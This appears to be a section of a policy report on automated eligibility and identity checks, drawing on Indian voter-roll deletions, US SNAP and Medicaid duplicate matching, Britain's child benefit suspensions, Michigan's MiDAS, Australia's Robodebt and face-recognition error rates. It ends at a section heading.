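In September, an anonymous whistleblower described a rushed federal effort to find "unlawful voters" in California, according to a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026). The whistleblower alleged that managers expected each immigration officer to investigate 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes per person, and to accept the voter data as accurate, although the department admitted augmenting it with "supplemental magic". Training materials acknowledged that some of the people investigated would be citizens. Some of those citizens would end up with federal law enforcement records, and restoring their voter registration would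 not undo that harm.

It is unclear whether those names came from the July count. The department does not seem to have published a verified total for any of the four states since then.

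## Software checks of India's voter rolls

India's Election Commission controls voter rolls nationwide, whereas each US state keeps its own. The Commission has twice used software to flag doubtful voters in bulk. In 2015 it linked voter records to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to find duplicates. Like Crosscheck, this could treat two people as one. In 2025 and 2026 it compared current voters with rolls about two decades old. This check worked more like Georgia's rule but flagged far more people.

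By law, a registration officer in each constituency decides who stays on the roll. Booth-level officers, who each cover the voters of one polling station, visit homes and collect forms.

### Linking voters to Aadhaar in 2015

The 2015 program aimed to link every voter identity card to an Aadhaar number and delete duplicates, according to The News Minute. A shared Aadhaar number is better evidence of a duplicate than a shared name and birthdate, but the comparison works only if both entries have a number. In Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, officials had linked only 45% of voters, compared with 84% in the rest of the state, according to The Hindu. If every entry there was equally likely to have a number, both entries in a duplicate pair would have had one about a fifth of the time (0.45 × 0.45).

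Telangana also used its State Resident Data Hub, which linked separate government databases by Aadhaar number. The Leaflet's *Disenfranchised by Aadhaar* reports that the hub supplied lists of potential duplicates and that registration officers deleted everyone on them without checking. The rules required a notice and up to three home visits. In a letter of August 8, 2015, Bhanwar Lal, then the state's chief electoral officer, admitted that staff had not done the home checks properly in 24 Hyderabad constituencies, according to NDTV's *In RTI Reply To Telangana Voter Deletions, Poll Commission Admits Lapses* (2019).

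Three days later, an interim order of the Supreme Court in a wider case about Aadhaar stopped the linking. Officials had already deleted about 800,000 names in Hyderabad. Estimates for the whole program vary:

- A later court petition counted 2.7 million deletions in Telangana and 1.9 million in neighboring Andhra Pradesh, according to South First's *SC seeks ECI’s reply on petition challenging deletion of 46 lakh names*.
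- Activists quoted by The Wire said the linking had shut nearly 5.5 million voters out in the two states.
- Telangana's roll fell by 3,109,302 names, or 11%, between the start of 2015 and the start of 2018. That is a net change over three years, so it also reflects deaths, new voters and later revisions.

Many people learned that they were off the roll when they went to vote in Telangana's state election on December 7, 2018. One was the badminton star Jwala Gutta, according to HuffPost India (2018).

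Rajat Kumar, the chief electoral officer by then, replied that voters had had many chances to re-enroll. About 2.6 million people registered before that election and 1.77 million in a drive afterwards, but he did not say how many of them had been on the roll before. He estimated that perhaps fewer than 5% of the deleted voters had enrolled again and concluded that most deletions were genuine. A low rate would be expected if the deleted entries were dead people and duplicates, but also if eligible voters gave up or didn't know they had been deleted. Even 5% of three million deleted voters would be 150,000 people.

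The engineer Srinivas Kodali challenged the deletions in court because the Commission had not disclosed its algorithm. Telangana's election office denied that officers had relied solely on software, according to The News Minute's *EC deleted voter data in Telugu states based on a software algorithm*. The state's High Court dismissed the petition in April 2022, and that December the Supreme Court agreed to examine it. Without the algorithm, nobody can tell how many voters were deleted because the software wrongly matched two different people. Other deletions may have been false non-matches, if the software treated a voter without a linked Aadhaar number as absent.

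### Bihar and the Commission's defense

In June 2025, the Commission ordered a Special Intensive Revision of the roll in Bihar, a state with about 79 million voters, and later extended it to most of the country. Every voter had to return a form by July 25 or be left off the draft roll, and anyone not on the 2003 roll also had to prove eligibility with documents. Under US law, a voter suspected of having moved generally stays on the roll through two federal elections, while the Bihar revision removed voters by default if they did not respond.

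The draft roll left out about 6.5 million people. The Commission classed 2.2 million of them as dead, 3.6 million as permanently moved or not found, and 700,000 as registered more than once. Officials then added 2.15 million names and removed 366,000 more before publishing the final roll, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026). Some of the added names must have been first-time voters, so at most a third of the 6.5 million got back on the roll at this stage.

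The Commission argued that such a revision was overdue because officials had made only routine updates for two decades, while cities grew, people migrated and duplicate entries accumulated. It also said that illegal migrants had got onto the rolls. Parties across the political spectrum had complained about accuracy, and the Commission said that even the petitioners mostly objected to its methods, not to the need for a revision. It trusted the 2003 roll because officials had gone from house to house to compile it. Booth-level officers delivered pre-filled forms, and the list of acceptable documents was longer than in 2003. Officials had to notify doubtful voters, give reasons for excluding them and allow two levels of appeal. Nobody appealed against the 366,000 later deletions, and the Commission cited this as evidence that the process was fair. It added that removal from the roll does not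 end anyone's citizenship.

The petitioners replied that people already on the roll were entitled to a presumption of citizenship, which the revision reversed. Voters could lose their registration for not returning a form, without the notice and hearing that the ordinary rules require. They also said the Commission had produced no evidence that the 2003 roll was more accurate than later ones.

While the case was pending, the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the 6.5 million names with reasons. It also told officials to accept Aadhaar cards as proof of identity, but not of citizenship. In May 2026, it upheld the Commission's power to carry out the revision.

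The Commission had decided not to use duplicate-finding software in Bihar. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, the Commission told the court that the software's results were variable and that many suspected duplicates, matched on similar personal details, had turned out not to be duplicates.

### Comparing West Bengal's voters with the 2002 roll

The next phase covered 12 states and territories, including West Bengal, which was due to hold an election in April 2026. To spare most people from producing documents, the Commission let voters point to their own entry, or a relative's, on the roll from about 2002, a process it called "mapping". More than 3.2 million people in West Bengal could not be mapped and were summoned to hearings.

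The Commission then used software to look for "logical discrepancies" among those who had been mapped. The Reporters' Collective lists five reasons for a flag:

- The relative's name differed from the name on the old roll.
- The voter was less than 15 or more than 45 years younger than the parent.
- The voter was less than 40 years younger than the grandparent.
- More than six voters had linked themselves to one ancestor.
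- The voter's gender did not seem to fit the name.

Rediff's *EC uploads SIR logical discrepancies list on website after SC order* (2026) puts the upper limit for the age gap between voter and parent at 50 years. The tests could plausibly catch people with no right to vote who claim a stranger as a parent, including several who choose the same stranger. But a couple with three children and six grandchildren has nine descendants who could all honestly name the same ancestor.

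The name test was the most error-prone. The old rolls were on paper and mostly in Bangla, the main language of West Bengal. According to The Reporters' Collective, computers digitized them, converted the names into English letters and compared the results with voters' forms. A member of the Oraon community might write the surname "Xalxo", but the software turned the Bangla spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also flagged people whose families had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md" or "Sheikh" to "Sk". eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to 'Byneerjnzee'* takes its title from one garbled result. These are false non-matches, like the one caused by the apostrophe in Katherine O'Neill's name in Georgia, but here the government's own conversion could create the difference.

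If the software garbled the old entries of only 5% of the state's roughly 76 million voters when converting the rolls, it would wrongly flag 3.8 million people. The Commission has published no accuracy test, and a senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that the digitization might have been 95% or 60% accurate. An internal letter of December 29, 2025 acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the conversion.

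It is unclear how much of this relied on AI, because the Commission has not disclosed its tools. Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, blamed AI tools for errors in digitizing the 2002 rolls, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven digitisation errors causing widespread hardship during SIR*. The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) describes the flagging itself as AI-driven. The age and family-size tests need only arithmetic, but AI could have helped to read the scans, convert the names or guess a voter's gender.

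### Flags, hearings and appeals

The software initially flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17% of voters. By January 2, 2026, the number had reportedly fallen to 9.5 million, and the Commission did not explain why. Later that month, accounts of a Supreme Court order gave the number as 12.5 million or, in SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR*, about 13.6 million.

The Commission told the court that registration officers signed notices only after considering each case, and that no notices were generated automatically. Officers told The Reporters' Collective that they printed notices in batches and signed 4,000 to 5,000 a day, sometimes with a few deputies. If four people split 4,000 notices over a ten-hour day, each would have 36 seconds per notice. By January 24, officials had prepared more than 15 million summonses, but only three million people had attended a hearing, and the final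 roll was due in three weeks.

The Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the flagged names in local offices. In February it criticized the software's assumptions about families as "not based on ground realities". It later assigned the unresolved cases to judicial officers. About 700 of them decided some six million cases in six weeks, roughly 200 a day each.

| Stage in West Bengal | People |
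|---|---|
| Flagged for logical discrepancies, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Awaiting a decision, end of February 2026 | about 6 million |
| Cleared by judicial officers | about 3.3 million |
| Ruled ineligible by judicial officers | about 2.7 million |
| Appeals that ended in inclusion, by August 7 | 75,443 |
| Appeals that ended in exclusion, by August 7 | 7,339 |

Even if all 2.7 million exclusions came from the logical-discrepancy list, about four-fifths of its flags had not led to exclusion before anyone appealed. According to Roy's *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (2026), the Commission instead emphasized that judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases before them. That rate is far too high to dismiss every flag as a spelling mistake, but it applies only to the cases that were still unresolved.

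The appeals cast doubt on many of those rejections. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR*, which is based on official figures, reports that 91% of the appeals decided by August 7 ended in inclusion. In November, the petitioners' lawyer Prashant Bhushan put the share at about 93% of just over 100,000 decisions, according to Webindia123's *WB SIR : SC directs tribunals to prioritise appeals of deleted voters* (2026). Neither share is an error rate for all 2.7 million exclusions, because tribunals had decided fewer than 3% of the appeals and may have started with the clearest cases. The 75,443 reversals alone are about 2.8% of the exclusions, which is a minimum for the error rate. Nearly all of these people got back on the roll too late to vote in April.

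The number of people who appealed against their exclusion is disputed. In August, only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals challenged an exclusion, and 81% sought to remove other voters, according to Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026). In November, the petitioners' lawyers counted 2.2 million appeals against exclusion and 1.6 million against inclusion. Many of the appeals against inclusion came from election officials. In about 7,000 polling booths, the Commission was seeking to exclude every voter who had been cleared, according to Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* (2026). Officials seem unlikely to have had individual evidence against all of them.

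On November 23, the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and told the Commission to appoint more tribunal members. At the tribunals' pace from March to August, deciding 2.2 million appeals would take about eleven years.

### Religion, district and sex

The flags were concentrated in Malda and Murshidabad, Muslim-majority districts on the border with Bangladesh, and in parts of Nadia and Kolkata with large Muslim populations. Malda and Murshidabad had relatively few unmapped voters, so most people there could point to an entry on the old roll. Reporting by The Reporters' Collective suggests that the software then flagged voters over differences in spelling, which are common in Muslim names. The Commission could answer that people who had falsely claimed an ancestor would also be mapped, and would show up only in the second check.

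That answer is less convincing in Madhya Pradesh, where the same software flagged 23.5 million people, or 41% of voters, although the state has no international border. What happened after a flag also depended on where the voter lived. West Bengal summoned people to hearings, while officials in other states largely abandoned the follow-up.

Three United Nations human rights experts warned the Indian government in May 2026 that the revision might be excluding many Muslims and people of Bengali descent, according to The News Minute. They also questioned the reliability of AI flagging. The election analyst Prannoy Roy found that deletions disproportionately affected Muslims and women, but news organizations disagreed about whether this had affected the election, which Banerjee's party lost. As with the US lists, showing that the software was wrong more often about one group would require data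 on the share of flags later overturned, by religion and sex.

### What the Commission has not published

The Commission has not disclosed how different two names had to be to trigger a flag, or how it changed the software during the revision. Outsiders therefore can't separate conversion errors from real inconsistencies, or tell whether the drop to 9.5 million came from better software or from officials clearing cases. They also can't tell how many ineligible people the checks caught.

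The Commission could answer much of this without releasing its code. People could compare the forms of a random sample of flagged voters with the scanned 2002 pages and count how many names matched in the original Bangla. If the sample covered several districts, it would also show whether the error rate was higher for Muslim voters.

In October 2026, the Supreme Court said it had allowed the logical-discrepancy category only as an interim arrangement and had not decided whether it was lawful, according to Jain's *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* (2026). The judges asked how someone already on the old roll could be in that category.

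## Automated eligibility checks in public benefits: audits and inquiries

Benefit agencies compare records much as election offices do. Benefit agencies' mistakes are usually discovered sooner, because a family notices missing money within weeks. Officials have also reviewed long lists of flagged people to count the mistakes. A wrong decision can start with a false match, incomplete data, or a bad inference from accurate data. If the person doesn't reply, the default rule then determines what happens to them.

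### Food aid in two states

The benefits check most similar to Crosscheck looks for people who receive food aid from two states at once. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helped an average of 41.7 million people a month in fiscal year 2024. Nobody may collect it from two states in the same month, except some residents of shelters for battered women. In 2018, Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to build a national matching system, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Requirement for Interstate Data Matching To Prevent Duplicate Issuances* (2022) sets out the rules, and all states must comply by October 2027.

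Each working day, a state sends the clearinghouse a record of every SNAP participant with a Social Security number on file. The state first runs the name, number and birthdate through a hash function, as ERIC's members do, so the clearinghouse never holds the details. All three must agree for a match. In a pilot that began with five southern states in 2014, evaluators found that matches on all three fields were valid "with virtually no exceptions", while matches on the Social Security number alone often came from typing errors. The rule includes no numerical error rate for either method.

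This test is much stronger than Crosscheck's because it would not match two different people named David Moore. If it also failed to match Katherine O'Neill's two records, the worst result would be an undetected duplicate.

A state may not deny, suspend or reduce benefits because of a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. If the other state doesn't respond within ten days, the state handling the application must continue processing it. But if a household already receiving benefits doesn't respond to a notice about a match, the state closes the case or removes the matched person from it, depending on how the household reports changes.

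Duplicates were rare even before the pilot. In May 2014, between 0.09% and 0.17% of each state's participants were also receiving benefits in another pilot state. After a year, the number of duplicates had fallen by 46%. The results varied widely, with Mississippi's monthly average dropping from 882 to 166 and Florida's only from 3,383 to 2,446. States did best when the check ran automatically inside the software that caseworkers already used.

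Few of these cases look like fraud. In 47% of them, the other members of the person's household were not getting benefits twice, which suggests that one person had moved out and nobody had updated the case.

### Federal counts of duplicates

In 2025, USDA asked states for their SNAP records and searched them for duplicates itself. Fortune (2025) reported the department's claim that about 500,000 people, or 2.7% of participants in the states that complied, were receiving benefits more than once. In a preliminary report in May 2026, USDA (2026) listed 108,670 flags for people in more than one state and 247,575 for people who appeared more than once within a state. These add up to about 356,000, and USDA doesn't explain in the report why this total differs from the earlier figure.

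USDA based these flags on the Social Security number alone, the method its own clearinghouse rule had rejected because of typing errors. The department separately flagged 441,572 records with a "dummy" number such as 111-11-1111, and the report doesn't mention whether the duplicate count excludes them. If it includes them, strangers with the same dummy number would be falsely matched, much as voters with first-of-the-month birthdays are.

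The interstate flags equal about 0.6% of participants in the 29 states and territories that supplied data, several times the rate in the pilot. Some increase is expected, since a search across 29 states can find duplicates that a search across five would miss. USDA asked states to review samples of the flags but published no figure for how many were correct. It still valued the interstate flags at $245 million by multiplying their number by $2,256, the average annual benefit, which assumes that every flag represents a full year of wrongful payments.

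The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Ohio's Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) found anomalies in the data for more than 17,000 of 917,000 households, including people who seemed to receive benefits in two counties in the same month. Ohio explained that its system adds a new record, with the same Social Security number, whenever a person's details change. If so, the two records were correctly matched to one person, but a change of address was mistaken for a second payment. The inspectors could not confirm Ohio's explanation from the data they had, and their report cautions that the anomalies "may or may not represent actual errors". Some were errors, since Ohio's subscription to the federal list of deaths had lapsed for four months.

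The inspectors first questioned $59.7 million of Ohio's payments and later reduced the amount to $13.3 million, according to a POLITICO article reposted in the Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* (2026). Ohio disputed even the lower figure. A former USDA employee said that Georgia's initial total of about $280 million had fallen by about 95%. John Walk, the inspector general, called such revisions a routine part of the process.

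States will soon have a financial reason to act on doubtful flags. From October 2027, most will have to pay part of SNAP's benefit costs, with the amount based on their payment error rates. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a think tank that supports the program, argues that this rewards states for reducing errors in ways that deny help to eligible people.

### Medicaid in two states

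Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has the same problem with people who move. States often pay private insurers a monthly fee for each member, so a state can keep paying for someone who has moved away, even if that person never sees a doctor there.

On July 17, 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, announced that 2.8 million people were "potentially" enrolled twice, at a cost of about $14 billion a year (CMS (2025)). According to The Washington Times (2025), in an average month of 2024 about 1.2 million people were enrolled in Medicaid or the related children's program in two or more states, and another 1.6 million had Medicaid or the children's program along with a subsidized private plan. Only the first group resembles the people Crosscheck was meant to find.

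The announcement did not identify its data sources, as the law firm Manatt pointed out, so outsiders can't estimate how many matches were false. The finance chief of the insurer Molina Healthcare told investors that there were "a lot of errors in the numbers", according to *Molina CFO* in Becker's. Molina earns money from enrollment, so it had an interest in saying so. Within a day, the House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Applauds CMS' Efforts to Rein in Duplicate Enrollment* (2025) dropped the qualification "potentially" and described all 2.8 million as "improperly enrolled".

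The agency planned to send each state a one-time list and have it recheck eligibility. The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes the check permanent. It requires a national system by October 2029, to which states must submit enrollees' Social Security numbers every month. Matching on Social Security numbers should prevent most false matches but, as in Kentucky's voter removals, won't show which state a person lives in now. A state that closes the wrong Medicaid case could leave a patient uninsured.

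### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose the benefit, but HMRC may not hear from them for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find these families.

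Airlines send passengers' details to the government before a flight, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also used only air travel records at first, so a family who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

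In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and found 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these for other reasons and investigated the rest, finding 2,245 ineligible (about 1.1% of the sample) and clearing 1,938. As in the hypothetical 99%-accurate check, few claimants were ineligible, so nearly half of the flags were wrong even though the travel data wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants.

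Before contacting anyone in the pilot, experienced staff checked tax records for evidence that the person was still working in Britain. HMRC removed this step when it expanded the program in August 2025, because those staff were not available and it thought the check was too complicated for temporary workers. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun. Some of the flagged absences dated from before the child was born.

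| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by tax records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to all 23,794 people as soon as it opened their cases. At least 14,156 of these suspensions, or 59%, were wrong. The National Audit Office gave a lower figure, "over 8000", in a summary on its website, apparently because it left out people cleared through tax records.

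Members of Parliament called the decision to drop the tax check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. They were right, but dropping the check explains only 5,327 of the wrongful suspensions, or 38%. The other 8,829 people would probably have lost their payments anyway, since HMRC had also suspended everyone it contacted in the pilot, 39% of whom were eligible. The main fault was a default rule that suspended payments before making enquiries, based on incomplete data. False matches played a smaller part, though auditors found some travel records attached to the wrong person.

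Both percentages are slightly uncertain. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have been ineligible. It also ended the benefits of people who never replied, so some of the 9,010 may have been eligible.

Most claimants probably received the form for travelers to European countries, which had 14 pages and 73 questions and asked for evidence such as bank statements and a doctor's letter. HMRC had expected replying to be only a small burden. By the end of December it had finished 93% of eligible claimants' cases, and about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting in the new year. As of April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

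HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because its staff had decided on each suspension. But staff review gave claimants little protection, because the staff opened 5,240 cases in one week of October and no longer had the tax check that would have shown them which flags were wrong.

The program still saved an estimated £60 million, and the National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep trying new methods. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked tax records first, included ferry and rail journeys, and given people a month to answer before suspending payments. It restarted with 50 cases a week.

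### MiDAS: fraud findings without a caseworker

From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked for conflicts between what unemployed people and their employers had reported. As the federal appeals court that covers Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people no longer checked after their benefits ended. If no answer came within ten days, the software automatically determined that the person had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

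Some of the conflicts did not exist because, the court explained, MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight weeks in which they truthfully reported no earnings.

Michigan's MiDAS system had found fraud in 53,633 cases by August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% rate is the best-known figure, but it covers only the first group of cases reviewed. In a later batch of about 28,000, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance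 fraud determinations* (2017). By August 2017 it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in all, reversed about 44,000, or 70%, and begun refunding $20.8 million (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

In 2018, IEEE Spectrum split the final total by how the agency had reached each decision. Software alone decided 40,195 cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. A person took some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. This suggests that human involvement helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud.

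A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the case fraud. Some people whose cases were reversed may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

The final review covered people who had not appealed. About 44,000 of them had been wrongly found to have committed fraud and had either accepted the penalty or never learned of it. Michigan's experience shows that an absence of appeals is weak evidence of fairness, though India's Election Commission cited it to defend its deletions in Bihar. Michigan's notices were part of the problem. The state's auditor general found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, FOX 17 (2016) reported.

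The records MiDAS compared generally belonged to the right person, but it wrongly inferred fraud from discrepancies between them. Its default rule also treated people who did not respond as guilty of fraud.

### Robodebt: an accurate record and a false inference

Australia made the averaging error on a national scale. From 2015, its welfare agency compared the income people on benefits reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips when the two seemed to conflict. Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the agency asked the person to explain the difference instead. If they didn't, or couldn't find old payslips, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

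Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, receives unemployment benefit and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then works for the second half, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the agency would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. It would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

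The tax record is hers and the amount is correct, so better matching or better data would not help. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who move in and out of benefits are among the least likely to have steady pay.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

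These totals don't give an error rate like Michigan's, because the court held that averaging could not prove a debt. It did not find that all 433,000 people had reported their income correctly. Some probably did owe money, but the scheme could not distinguish them from the rest.

### Renewals without paperwork

The same kind of data can keep eligible people on a program. People usually have to renew Medicaid every year, and federal rules require states to first try to renew coverage using information they already have, such as wage records. If the data confirms that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without the person having to do anything.

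The largest test came after the pandemic, when states resumed eligibility reviews that Congress had suspended. The health research group KFF counted about 56 million people who kept their coverage, about 61% of them (roughly 34 million) through automatic renewal, without having to fill in a form. More than 25 million lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons, such as a missing form, without the state establishing that they were ineligible. Paper-based systems also exclude people. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three SNAP applicants is turned down because they don't complete the process.

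In 2023, the federal government found that automatic renewal systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia were checking whole households together. If the data could not confirm that a parent still qualified, the state asked for a form and could end the entire family's coverage if it didn't arrive, even though children qualify at higher incomes. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back. These errors could occur even when the wage data were accurate, because the software applied one person's result to the rest of the family.

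### Medicaid's work requirement

The 2025 budget law will require many adults under 65 on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt. The requirement takes effect by January 2027 unless a state gets extra time. States can verify this only in part from the data available to them, but they must check that data before they ask the person for proof. If they find no proof, they send a notice, and the person has 30 days to respond before losing coverage.

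Payroll records can confirm a regular job but usually miss casual work, self-employment, volunteering and caring for a relative. An empty record shows only that no employer reported wages. A state that treats it as evidence of idleness makes the same kind of error that Georgia made with its exact-match rule.

Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a judge stopped it. A survey of the target group by Sommers and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, found that more than 95% already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Arkansas had used data to excuse many people from reporting. Those who lost coverage had not been cleared by the data and then did not report, and many of them had not heard of the rule or found the online system hard to use.

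Averaging wages over a quarter could work in people's favor. A person also meets the test by earning at least $580 in a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, but many state wage records give only a quarterly total. If a state accepts $1,740 in a quarter as proof for all three months, it will pass some people who earned the whole amount in one month. Robodebt used the same kind of averaging to create debts. If a state uses it only to confirm eligibility, and asks everyone else for more information, the averaging errors would cost the program a little money without harming eligible people.

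The national requirement is too new for any reliable measure of how often the checks are wrong.

### Machine learning and language models

MiDAS, Robodebt and the British travel check went wrong without machine learning. Fixed rules at least make it possible to reconstruct a mistake, as in the averaging example. A model that learns from past cases is harder to check, because it may reproduce the pattern of earlier investigations.

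Amsterdam tested such a model, called Smart Check, on welfare applications in 2023. It scored each application for the risk of error, and officials investigated those with high scores. MIT Technology Review and its partners reported in 2025 that an early version had wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality. The city adjusted the training data to correct this. In the live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it. Unlike Michigan and Australia, Amsterdam measured errors by group before relying on its system.

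In 2024, Nevada hired Google to build a language model tool that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling, which a human referee then reviews. A draft can save hours of work in a system with long delays, and faster appeals would have helped people in Michigan. But a referee who is short of time may sign a draft without checking it against the evidence. HMRC's staff faced a similar risk when they processed thousands of suspensions a week.

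Published error rates for language models in real benefit decisions are scarce. An agency could measure them by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer. The sample would have to include both people the model approved and people it rejected. Michigan's reviews covered only people the software had accused, so they can't show how many fraudulent claims the software missed.

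## Identity verification by face and document: laboratory tests and field trials

An agency cannot tell from name matching whether the person filling in a form is the person named on it. Somebody who has stolen David Moore's name, birthdate and Social Security number will match his records. Many US benefit and tax agencies now ask online applicants to photograph an identity document and their own face, and software compares the two. The comparison can still produce false matches and false non-matches.

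### From a license to a verified account

Remote identity proofing has three steps, as Cruz Cain (2026) explained in *Identity Verification*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). If David Moore of Topeka applied, they would work like this:

1. Resolution: he enters his details and photographs his license. The verification service compares them with a source such as motor vehicle records to work out which David Moore he claims to be.
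2. Validation: the service checks that the license is genuine, for example by looking for signs that someone has altered the image.
3. Verification: he takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the license. He then enters a code sent to his phone.

Many services also test for "liveness", checking that the camera is filming a living person and not a printed photo or a recording. Glare on the license, a phone account in a relative's name, or a problem at any other point can stop a genuine applicant. The resolution step still relies on matching records, so the apostrophe in Katherine O'Neill's name could cause a mismatch before any software compares her face.

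### One-to-one comparison and one-to-many search

A one-to-one comparison, such as checking a selfie against a license photo, is meant to confirm that applicants are who they say they are. A one-to-many search compares a face with every photo in a database to find out whose it is. A visa office might use one to find an applicant it had refused under another name.

In both cases, the software turns each photo into a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score reaches the agency's threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the score is not a probability and that every developer uses its own scale.

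Raising the threshold prevents some false matches but causes more false non-matches. Suppose a low threshold lets through 1 impostor in 10,000 and rejects 1% of genuine applicants, while a higher one lets through 1 in 100,000 and rejects 3%. Among a million genuine applicants, the higher threshold would turn away 20,000 more.

In a one-to-one check, a false non-match counts against the applicant, as it does under Georgia's exact-match rule. A false match lets in an impostor and harms the person whose identity the impostor has taken. One-to-many searches for duplicates or suspects resemble Crosscheck, because a match counts against the person. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid searched customers' faces in this way, and the Federal Trade Commission found that its system produced thousands of false matches. The resemblance depends on the purpose of the search. When an airline boards passengers by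 searching a gallery of ticket holders, a failure to find a match counts against the passenger.

### How false matches grow with the database

Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search for one face among 10,000 strangers has about a 1% chance of a false match, but a search among a million produces one on average. An agency looking for duplicates has to compare every possible pair, so false matches increase much faster as the list grows, as they did for voters with the same name.

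| People in the database | Expected false matches, searching for one face | Expected false matches, comparing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1 | 500,000 |
| 12 million | 12 | 72 million |

By this measure, names and birthdates do surprisingly well. Goel and colleagues' 104 million vote records contained roughly 740,000 coincidental matches, or about one for every 7 billion pairs. Comparing faces at a rate of one false match per million pairs would produce more than 5 billion false matches in the same number of records. An agency could set a much stricter threshold, and some search software doesn't compare every pair independently, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, face recognition alone would be a poor way to search a whole voter roll for duplicates. Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service, says it does not perform one-to-many searches,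 according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*.

### What NIST's tests show about accuracy and groups

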